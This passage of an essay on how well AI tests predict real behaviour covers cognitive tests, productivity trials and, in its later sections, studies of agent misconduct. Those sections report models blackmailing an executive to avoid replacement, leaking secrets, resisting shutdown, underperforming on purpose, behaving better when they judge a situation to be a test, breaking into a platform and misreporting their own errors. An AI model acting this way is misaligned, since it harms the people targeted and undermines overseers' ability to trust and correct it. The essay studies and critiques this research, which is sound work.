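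Patel also counts written reasoning as a way of avoiding the test. This is less convincing, because a model that reasons in words still has to identify each colour in an image where the word conflicts with it. People also seem to use inner speech to remind themselves what to do next, and researchers don't disqualify them for it. Researchers could avoid much of the argument by reporting separate scores for immediate answers, answers after reasoning, and answers using code.

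Patel thinks the weakness matters beyond coloured words, because an AI system needs similar control to follow instructions through a long and complicated task. But he says few tasks require a model to overcome such a strong habit. If so, a model that fails the Stroop task could still follow most instructions well, and only tests on those other tasks can show whether it does.

### Garden paths and misleading questions

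Garden-path tests of AI models originally compared a model's surprisal with people's reading times. In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) instead asked people and models the same questions. For example, after "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", they asked either "Did the deer run into the woods?" or "Did the man hunt the deer?" People answered 95 per cent of the first kind of question correctly but 37 per cent of the second. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 78 per cent.

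In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, released in October 2025, the same researchers tested 31 models on four types of garden-path sentence and three other hard structures, such as "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored". This literally means that people can ignore head injuries, but most readers take it to mean the opposite. The high-effort scores in the table are calculated from the gains the researchers report for each type of sentence.

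| | Garden-path sentences | Other hard sentences |
|---|---|---|
| People | 25.8% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 46.8% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | About 88% | About 93% |

Amouyal and his colleagues suggest that the other structures mainly strain memory, of which models have plenty, while a garden-path sentence requires the reader to discard a wrong interpretation. The last row of the table shows that GPT-5 could usually do this if it reasoned for longer, but reasoning made some of the smaller models worse.

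The table is not a fair comparison between people and models. People saw each word for less than half a second, could not look back, and had five seconds to answer. The models received the whole sentence at once, along with several examples of correct answers. It is fairer to compare a model's answers to garden-path sentences with its answers to matched baseline sentences.

For the sentence about the deer, the baseline was "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted". This wording does not mislead readers, but people still answered only 19 per cent of questions about such sentences correctly, compared with 13 per cent for the garden-path version. The problem is the question, because the sentence does not say what the man hunted. The accurate answer is "not necessarily", as the researchers acknowledge. They counted "no" as correct, but someone who says "yes" may be making a reasonable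 guess.

GPT-5 at low effort got 32 per cent right on this type of garden-path sentence and did worse on the baseline, so its low score does not show a garden-path effect. On the other three types, it did better on the baselines than on the garden-path sentences, as people do. Amouyal and colleagues propose that models resemble people when they are in a "sweet spot", neither so weak that they fail both versions nor so strong that they pass both. That rule makes sense in general, but GPT-5 was not too strong for this type of sentence, since it got most of them wrong.

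Other sentences in the first study avoid the problem. In "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly", the boy washed himself, so the answer to "Did the boy wash the dog?" is clearly "no". With such verbs, both people and models showed a larger gap between garden-path sentences and their baselines. When the researchers asked models to split each sentence into two, nearly all did well on the baselines and worse on the garden paths. The image generator DALL-E 3 drew the boy washing the dog. These results are good evidence that garden paths mislead models too.

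The measure also has to suit the model. Some language models use the words on both sides of the one they are processing. They already have the rest of the sentence when they reach "ran", so the start of the sentence never misleads them the way it misleads a reader. Baitalik and Datta (2026), in *Garden Path Recovery in Causal and Masked Language Models*, found a smaller jump in difficulty at that word for these models than for models that process text from left to right. They warn that the two kinds of score have to be calculated differently, so the numbers are not directly comparable. They also excluded two of their seven models because repeated values suggested a fault in the scoring.

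### When a copied experiment gives the wrong answer

*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) shows that a direct copy of a human experiment can mislead badly. In the original experiment, people read a garden-path sentence, such as the one about the deer, and then completed a fragment such as "While the nurse washed". They mentioned something that the nurse washed in 33.6 per cent of completions after a garden-path sentence and 29.1 per cent after a version with a comma. The reading they had abandoned, in which the man hunts the deer, apparently still influenced their completions.

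Ding ran this comparison on 12 models. Most of those from Llama and Qwen, two families of open models, showed the opposite pattern. In the largest Llama model, a garden-path sentence lowered the share of such completions by 17.6 percentage points. One could easily have concluded that these models drop the abandoned reading completely.

The actual reason was punctuation. After a sentence without a comma, the models often wrote another garden-path sentence without one, such as "While the nurse washed the baby cried". The nurse is not washing the baby in this sentence, so the sentence counted against the effect. The people in the original experiment spoke their answers, so commas could not affect those answers in this way.

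Ding controlled for punctuation with four sentences. All of them begin "While the man" and end "into the woods", and the table gives the words in between:

| | No comma | Comma |
|---|---|---|
| **Verb that can take an object** | hunted the deer ran | hunted, the deer ran |
| **Verb that cannot** | slept the deer ran | slept, the deer ran |

Only the top left sentence encourages the reader to treat the deer as an object. Ding measured how much each sentence increased a model's tendency to treat the noun in the next fragment as an object. Subtracting the lower sentence's score from the upper one's in each column removes the effect of the comma, and subtracting the second column's result from the first's removes the effect of the verb. The remainder was positive in all 22 models tested this way and, on average, about three quarters as large as the effect of a sentence in which the man did hunt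 the deer.

Ding then looked for the source of the effect. A model that reads from left to right stores an internal state for each word and uses it when processing later words. The model computes the states for "the deer" before it reaches "ran", so they still reflect the mistaken reading. When Ding replaced them with the states from the version with a comma, on average 37 per cent of the effect remained, and almost none remained in the two largest models. Replacing the states for "ran into the woods" left the effect intact.

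The replacement itself might have caused the damage, just as surgery can harm an animal whatever the surgeon removes. To check, Ding also inserted states for "the deer" from another context where the model had parsed it as an object. Between 70 and 111 per cent of the effect then remained, so the original loss came mainly from removing the mistaken reading.

Models that answered "yes" to "Did the man hunt the deer?" more often after the garden-path version also seemed to keep the wrong reading. But across sentences, these answers had no positive relationship with the effect on later completions, although each measure was consistent on its own. Researchers who report that a model "keeps the wrong interpretation" therefore have to say which measure the claim is based on.

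### Dogs, infants and unfair tests

Psychologists distinguish between the ability someone has (competence) and what they do on a particular task (performance). In 2020 Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines. A failure may mean the ability is missing, or that something about the task got in the way.

In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz give an example from research on dogs. An experimenter hides a treat in a container, moves the container out of the dog's sight, leaves the treat in a new place and shows the dog that the container is empty. Dogs often fail to find the treat, and early researchers concluded that they do not understand that hidden objects continue to exist. Later researchers discovered that the container distracted the dogs, so they followed it instead of the treat. Other tests now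 suggest that dogs do understand that hidden objects continue to exist.

Language models have trouble with long sums for a similarly irrelevant reason. They process text in chunks called tokens, and a model may treat "100" as one token but split a longer number in an awkward place. Grouping the digits from right to left, the direction in which people add on paper, can greatly improve the answers.

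Defenders of a model can also use the distinction as an excuse, blaming any failure on the task. The research on dogs suggests how to avoid this. Researchers identified the container as the obstacle, and dogs then succeeded on tests that didn't use one. Similarly, someone who blames tokens for a wrong sum can change the tokens and see whether the answer improves.

Success can be just as misleading, as it was with Clever Hans. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes tests in which models had to work out the rule that changes one grid of colours into another. When people produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent for models. The models received the colours as numbers, and some of their rules used the sizes of those numbers,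 which were irrelevant to the puzzle. When the models received pictures, they sometimes stated the right rule but failed to produce the right grid. The scores therefore overestimated the models' understanding when the grids were given as numbers and underestimated it when they were given as pictures.

Melanie Mitchell thinks AI researchers should learn from people who study infants and animals, because both groups test minds that may work very differently from an adult human's. In a 2007 experiment, infants watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down, and they usually reached for the helper. In 2012, other researchers noticed that the climber bounced at the top only in the helping scene. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, infants preferred the puppet that pushed the climber down. The original team objected to details of the new scenes. In 2024, a replication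 across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

She considers this kind of argument rare in AI research. She mainly recommends designing control experiments that test for other ways of getting the same answer, including experiments that would disprove the researcher's own idea. She also recommends creating new variations on the test items, being more curious about how a system reaches its answers, studying its errors closely, and giving negative results more respect. She adds that researchers should be aware of how readily they see human qualities in machines.

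Her broader objection is that tests made for people rely on assumptions about human mechanisms. A medical exam only needs to sample what a student knows because a student who answers correctly can usually do much else that a doctor needs to do. A model that has absorbed millions of exam questions may not have those other abilities. Human tests can still be useful for models, but researchers have to check again that the score reflects the wider ability.

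### From a score to a mechanism

A model that succeeds at a task shows that its mechanism is sufficient for the task, but the mechanism may not be necessary, because others may work too. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) warn against confusing the two in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*. Some researchers had suggested that certain visual reasoning tasks require feedback, in which later stages of processing send signals back to earlier ones, but Funke and colleagues found evidence that feedback might not be necessary for these tasks.

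Patel's explanation of the Stroop results is worth testing more strictly. Researchers would start with one fixed version of an open model, newly made images and at least twenty wordings of the instruction. The lists would contain conflicting words, scrambled words, office words or strings of X, and each kind would appear at every length.

The kind of errors a model makes should show whether reading the words causes them. A model that cannot suppress the word "green" printed in blue ink should answer "green", while one that has lost its place should give the ink colour of a neighbouring word. Dolan reports that the models in Patel's study went back to reading the words, which supports Patel's description of the errors but not yet his explanation of their cause.

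To test the cause, researchers would look for internal features that help the model name the ink color, as Xiaoyang Hu did. They would then predict the effect of changing those features before running the experiment. Weakening the features should make the model name the written word more often, and strengthening them should improve accuracy on long lists. Neither change should affect accuracy on strings of X. Weakening the same number of randomly chosen features should have a much smaller effect. Otherwise, the result might only show that damaging a model makes it perform worse.

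If strengthening the features restored performance on long lists, that would mean the transformer can suppress reading but does so too weakly. If researchers could not find such features, or if strengthening them made no difference, Patel's explanation would become more plausible, though they might have missed the right features. They would then need to repeat the work in other model families before making a claim about transformers in general. People outside the companies cannot do these experiments on closed models, so for many of the most capable systems they have to infer the mechanism from behaviour or from open models that may work differently.

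## Do constructed test scenarios show how AI agents behave in use?

Many AI models now work as agents, carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or an email account. A company that wants an agent to handle its email needs to know whether it will do the work well and whether it will do anything harmful along the way, but doesn't need a theory of the agent's attention. Developers test agents mostly on invented tasks and situations, so the old dispute about whether laboratory results hold outside the laboratory applies to these tests too.

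### Programmers who kept their best tasks back

Researchers usually measure what AI models can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a standard way of scoring the answers. By early 2025 the best models did well on programming benchmarks, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial to see whether they also sped up real programming. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the trial's summary. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools, mainly a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

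Tasks took 19 per cent longer when the developers could use AI, although both they and outside experts had expected it to save a lot of time. The models they used are now long out of date, so the figure does not describe current ones. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026).

| Group | Change in time with AI | Plausible range |
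|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR thinks the second trial probably underestimates the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had kept some tasks out of the study. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

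In an invented example, a developer has 100 tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts 40 of them to four hours each and makes no difference to the other 60, so the total falls from 1,000 hours to 760, a saving of 24 per cent. If the developer leaves 30 of the 40 tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the saving on the remaining 70 is only 9 per cent.

The 9 per cent would be a correct estimate for the tasks in the trial. Random assignment protected that comparison, but the prospect of it also kept other tasks out of the trial. Internal and external validity therefore conflicted here, whether or not they do in general. Internal validity suffered as well, because some developers did not finish tasks that they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Campbell and Stanley's list of threats includes this kind of uneven dropout.

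The problem had started in the first trial. A participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that important or daunting tasks were left out for fear of having to do them without AI. METR is considering several new designs. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade developers to submit all their tasks. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would stop them from holding back particular tasks, but would put off even more developers. METR might also give everyone the same fixed tasks, which would restore control but make the study more artificial.

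### Why 65 per cent is a failed task

A benchmark could also predict whether a model can do a job on its own. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested this by giving each of six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

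Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria that Epoch applies to its staff. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece of work. If a task has ten criteria and a model has an independent 65 per cent chance of meeting each, it will meet all ten only about 1 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per criterion, that rises to about 60 per cent. Real criteria are not independent, and some are much harder than others, but the example shows how a model can improve steadily for years before anyone can leave a task to it.

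The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and were worse at judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, although they were a confound created by its own limit.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on newer models. None of the six models met the standard for employees, including Fable 5.2, which had just reached a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

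Benchmarks still have some predictive value, since the weaker models with downloadable weights struggled even on the well-defined tasks in the October round. As with laboratory and field effects in psychology, a measure can rank things roughly correctly and still be a poor guide to their size. Epoch's test also has a selection bias. If the researchers keep removing tasks that models pass, models will always fail the ones that remain. They have already dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 can now usually do it, and Epoch has partly automated that work.

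The Remote Labor Index, a more varied test, gives similar results. It consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched the professional on 2.5 per cent of projects when the index first appeared, and that Fable 5 later reached 15.8 per cent. The newer models also had better supporting software, so the improvement may not be due to the models alone. Even so, the share of acceptable work is rising fast, though it started lower than benchmark scores would have suggested.

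### The agent and the executive's affair

Researchers can compare the quality of an agent's work with a professional's, but its conduct is harder to test because the worst behaviour is presumably rare. The best-known attempt is *Agentic Misalignment*, published in 2025 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A model is given the role of "Alex", an email agent at a fictional company called Summit Bridge. It reads company emails showing that an executive, Kyle Johnson, will have it shut down and replaced that afternoon, and that he is having an affair. It can send emails without anyone's approval.

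The researchers varied whether the emails threatened the model with replacement or made clear that it would stay. They also varied whether the model's standing instructions gave it a goal, such as serving American interests, that conflicted with the company's new direction. The table shows how often six of the 16 models attempted blackmail in 100 runs.

| Model | Threat and goal conflict | Threat only |
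|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |

In the control condition, with neither a threat nor a conflict, no model blackmailed anyone. The models still had the email account and knew about the affair, so these alone were not enough to produce blackmail. To study goal conflict without a threat, Anthropic used a second scenario, in which a rival company asks for secret defence blueprints. Every model leaked them, at rates from 4 to 100 per cent.

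Anthropic also told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage. This and two similar instructions reduced the blackmail rate from 96 to 37 per cent. So the experiment provides good evidence that, within the scenario, threats and conflicting goals make blackmail more likely, and that direct prohibitions make it less likely but don't prevent it.

### How often would it happen?

The scenario is contrived, as Anthropic acknowledges. The emails imply that colleagues have already failed to change Johnson's mind, that nobody can reach the chief executive in time, and that anyone who replaced Johnson would make the same decision. The researchers closed off these options, which a real agent would usually have, so that any misbehaviour would take one form that they could count.

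The researchers also revised the wording repeatedly to make two Claude models misbehave more often. Psychologists who wrote quiz questions to catch people out found far more overconfidence than those who drew questions at random. Similarly, the 96 per cent rate came from a deliberate search for bad behaviour, so it can't be taken as the rate in ordinary use. The rates for other companies' models are less affected, since nobody adjusted the scenario to them, but the scenario was still selected for its effect on similar systems.

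A hundred runs of one scenario also provide little evidence of how a model will behave in another. Llama 4 Maverick never attempted blackmail with the standard wording, but a small addition raised its rate to 12 per cent. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 with each of eight goals in the blueprint scenario, the rate of leaking ranged from 2 per cent with a goal of putting ethical principles first to 84 per cent with one about individual autonomy.

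To work out how often agents blackmail people in use, someone would have to know how common each situation is as well as how agents behave in it. These numbers are invented:

| Situation | How common | Blackmail rate | Cases in 100 million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threat, a secret and no other way out | 1 session in 10 million | 96% | About 10 |
| Everything else | Nearly all sessions | 1 in 100,000 | About 1,000 |

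Almost all the cases come from ordinary sessions, which the dramatic scenario does not cover. The control condition is closer to ordinary sessions, but it has far too few runs to help. Even if the true rate there were one in 1,000, there would be about a one in five chance of seeing no cases in the 1,600 control runs across all 16 models.

One good defence of such tests is Mook's argument that an experiment can show what is possible without showing how common it is. If a developer believes that safety training stops a model from ever blackmailing people, a single contrived counterexample refutes it. Anthropic mostly limits itself to claims about what is possible. It reported that it knew of no such behaviour in real deployments and did not expect the scenarios to be common, and described the work as a search for early warnings.

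The other reply is that real deployments are sometimes strange too. Companies connect agents to old email archives, give them badly written instructions and leave them running unattended. A combination of such conditions that arises once in ten million sessions will arise regularly if there are enough sessions. This is a reason to test odd situations, but developers still need some other way to decide which ones to test and how worried to be about each.

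### Lessons from Nim Chimpsky

A more damaging criticism is that many tests of this kind are weak even as laboratory experiments. In the 1970s, several researchers believed that apes they had raised were learning human sign language. The psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed videos of his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, signing and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting him. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs long and mostly repeated a request for an orange.

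In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute see the same faults in research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend. They object that much of the evidence is striking anecdotes, that many studies report how often a model misbehaved without comparing this with a control condition, and that researchers describe the results in terms of what models want or understand. They do not deny that models might scheme.

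Without a control condition, researchers can't tell what causes a model's rate of misbehaviour. Some researchers have told a model to finish a set of maths problems, then told it partway through to shut itself down. The model sometimes carries on, which they describe as resisting shutdown. But the two instructions conflict, so the model has to disobey one of them. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a comparison in which the model has to recommend one dessert but is told that another is better. If its responses were just as inconsistent there, the shutdown result would be evidence of how the model handles conflicting instructions in general.

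Some studies have a control condition that does not support the conclusion. In one, researchers instructed models to answer dangerous questions either correctly or wrongly, and the models complied. The study had internal validity, since the instruction clearly caused the difference, but it lacked construct validity. The researchers warned evaluators about models that hide their abilities, although the experiment showed only that models can do so when instructed. A study of cheating at chess defined cheating too loosely. It counted some moves as attempts to cheat merely because they were unexpected, on the ground that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but a bad player also makes unexpected moves.

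The blackmail experiment is better designed than most because it has a control condition, varies the suspected causes separately, and tests many models. Summerfield and colleagues criticise it mainly for its contrived story. Anthropic raises a related problem, which it calls a "Chekhov's gun" effect. The emails put an affair next to a threat, and a model trained on many stories may continue as a story would.

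An experimenter could test this by keeping the plot and changing what the emails reveal about Johnson. Instead of the affair, they might reveal that Johnson loves opera and that the company has spare tickets. If models offered Johnson the tickets about as often as they threatened to reveal the affair in the original scenario, the experiment would be measuring a readiness to use whatever information the emails supply, with no special tendency towards harm.

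Summerfield and colleagues compare a model in such a scenario to an actor, who can play a gangster without being likely to hurt anyone after the show. The comparison is useful for prediction because it suggests that a change of script may change the behaviour completely. It is less reassuring about safety, because an agent with a real email account sends real emails, and a threat harms the person who receives it just as much if the agent was playing a part.

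### Demand characteristics in machines

Orne's volunteers looked for clues to what the experimenter wanted and behaved accordingly. A model can respond to similar clues, such as invented company names or a set of emails in which every message matters to the plot. Test recognition, a model's ability to distinguish evaluation from use, has become one of the main reasons to doubt test results, because a model could pass by behaving well only when a situation looks like a test.

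To find out whether a model recognises a test, researchers mainly ask it directly or read the reasoning it writes before it acts. In one study that Summerfield and colleagues discuss, models read transcripts of conversations and were good at identifying which came from evaluations. Summerfield and his co-authors think it misleading to call this "evaluation awareness". A program that sorts photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes does not know whether its own computer is indoors. Their objection to the word is fair, but a test can give the wrong answer without any awareness if the model's behaviour depends on the clues that distinguish evaluations from other conversations.

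To measure how the behaviour changes, Anthropic added a notice to the blackmail scenario telling Claude Opus 4 that it was in either an evaluation or a real deployment and should first consider which. The table gives the results of 500 runs.

| What the model wrote | Share of runs | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| This is an evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| This is real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| Neither | 13.8% | Not reported |

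Anthropic concluded that its tests might underestimate how often models would misbehave in more realistic settings. That is possible, although people usually criticise artificial tasks for the opposite reason, that they produce effects that disappear elsewhere. But Anthropic did not randomly assign whether the model believed the scenario was real. Whatever led the model to write "this is real" in some runs may also have made blackmail more likely. Similarly, the readers who looked back in a garden-path sentence may have been the ones who had misread it. As Anthropic points out, the model's written reasoning may also be a poor record of what determined its answer.

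The notice itself had a larger effect than either conclusion. The figures in the table imply an overall blackmail rate of between 16 and 30 per cent with the notice, depending on the runs in the last row. Without it, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 86 or 96 per cent of runs, depending on the version of the scenario. With the notice, the rate was much lower even in runs where the model wrote that the situation was real. Anthropic suggests that models normally assume a situation is real unless someone raises the question. Alternatively, being told to think about evaluations may make a model more careful whether or not it decides the situation is real.

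A better-controlled experiment would randomly assign the clues that a scenario is a test. Half the runs would use invented companies and tidy emails, and half would use a real company's archive, with the same threat and secret added to both. Where researchers can access a model's internal workings, they could also weaken the features that distinguish tests from ordinary use and see whether the model behaves worse.

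Test recognition could also distort measurements of ability. In another study that Summerfield and colleagues describe, researchers told a model that its developers would not deploy it if it answered more than half of a set of questions correctly. The model then did worse than it had without that information. Its incentive was similar to that of a person who fails an army medical on purpose to avoid service.

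### Training on the test

Models, like people, can learn about a test before they take it. Anthropic published the code for its blackmail scenario so that others could repeat the work. This is good scientific practice, but it means the scenario and much discussion of it can end up in later models' training data. If a later model never attempts blackmail in this scenario, it may have become safer, or it may only have learned about the scenario during training.

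In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models in several ways to behave better in fictional ethical dilemmas. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test scores but not the models' conduct in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better, and the model's own misbehaviour on one test fell to about zero. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well and on documents about the principles Claude is supposed to follow also helped.

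The same score can therefore mean different things in two models. Before the training, a low blackmail rate might have been a reasonable sign of how a model behaves in other dilemmas. After training on similar cases, it mainly reflected the training. Kutasov and colleagues could detect this problem only because they had audits that did not resemble the training. Those audits were also constructed tests, so they show whether good conduct carries over to other tests, which still differ from ordinary use.

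Newer models also fail in other ways. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which recent models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. Like the blackmail scenario, these case studies show that such behaviour is possible. They also make it risky to infer general improvement from better results on last year's scenario, because the next failure may occur in a situation nobody thought to test.

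### Tests based on real incidents and ordinary use

Developers can make tests more realistic by basing them on real incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a later model, mentions a new evaluation that the company designed based on the incident. The situation is clearly possible, since it happened, but it is a single case that stood out because it was spectacular, and it took place inside an evaluation. A model's behaviour in a copy of it may be better evidence of how agents act under test than of how they act for a customer.

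To study ordinary use, developers would do better to follow Brunswik and draw situations at random from records of agents' actual work, with the users' permission and with personal details removed. They could stop each recorded session at a random point and let a new model take over in a simulated copy of the user's files and tools. These tests would show how a model handles the usual mixture of vague requests, broken links and missing passwords, without a contrived plot that might reveal the test. But they would contain hardly any of the rare situations that worry safety researchers most, so they could not replace constructed scenarios.

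### Checking predictions against deployment records

The surest way to find out whether tests predict behaviour in use is to check their predictions. Before releasing a model, a developer would publish the rates it expected for several well-defined behaviours in use, such as getting round an explicit restriction, reporting unfinished work as finished, or contacting an outsider without permission. An independent group would then examine a random sample of real sessions and publish the actual rates, including those that differed from the predictions.

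If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 sessions, the group would have to examine about 300,000 sessions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. People cannot read that many, so software would have to select the suspicious ones. Suppose it catches every real case but also flags one harmless session in 1,000. In a million sessions, it would flag about ten real cases and 1,000 false ones, which human reviewers would have to sort out. The group would also need people to read some unflagged sessions to find out what the software misses.

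Researchers should sensibly start with common, less serious behaviours, which would be much easier to check. With a dozen models and several kinds of behaviour, they could see whether the tests rank the models correctly and get the rates roughly right. They should compare dramatic scenarios, replayed sessions and plain benchmarks on the same models, since a developer with limited money needs to know which of these adds useful information. Users differ between models, so researchers would also have to weight the results by the kind of work, as in Pearl and Bareinboim's formula.

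A scenario set in a fictional company would be a useful measure, however contrived it looks, if a model's blackmail rate there predicted how often it ignored restrictions in real companies. Otherwise, developers could still use the scenario to discover what a model is capable of, but they should stop treating a falling rate as evidence that customers are safer. Capability benchmarks could be checked in a similar way. Epoch could use benchmark scores to forecast which of its tasks a new model will complete to the standard of its staff, then let the model try them all, including those that earlier models passed.
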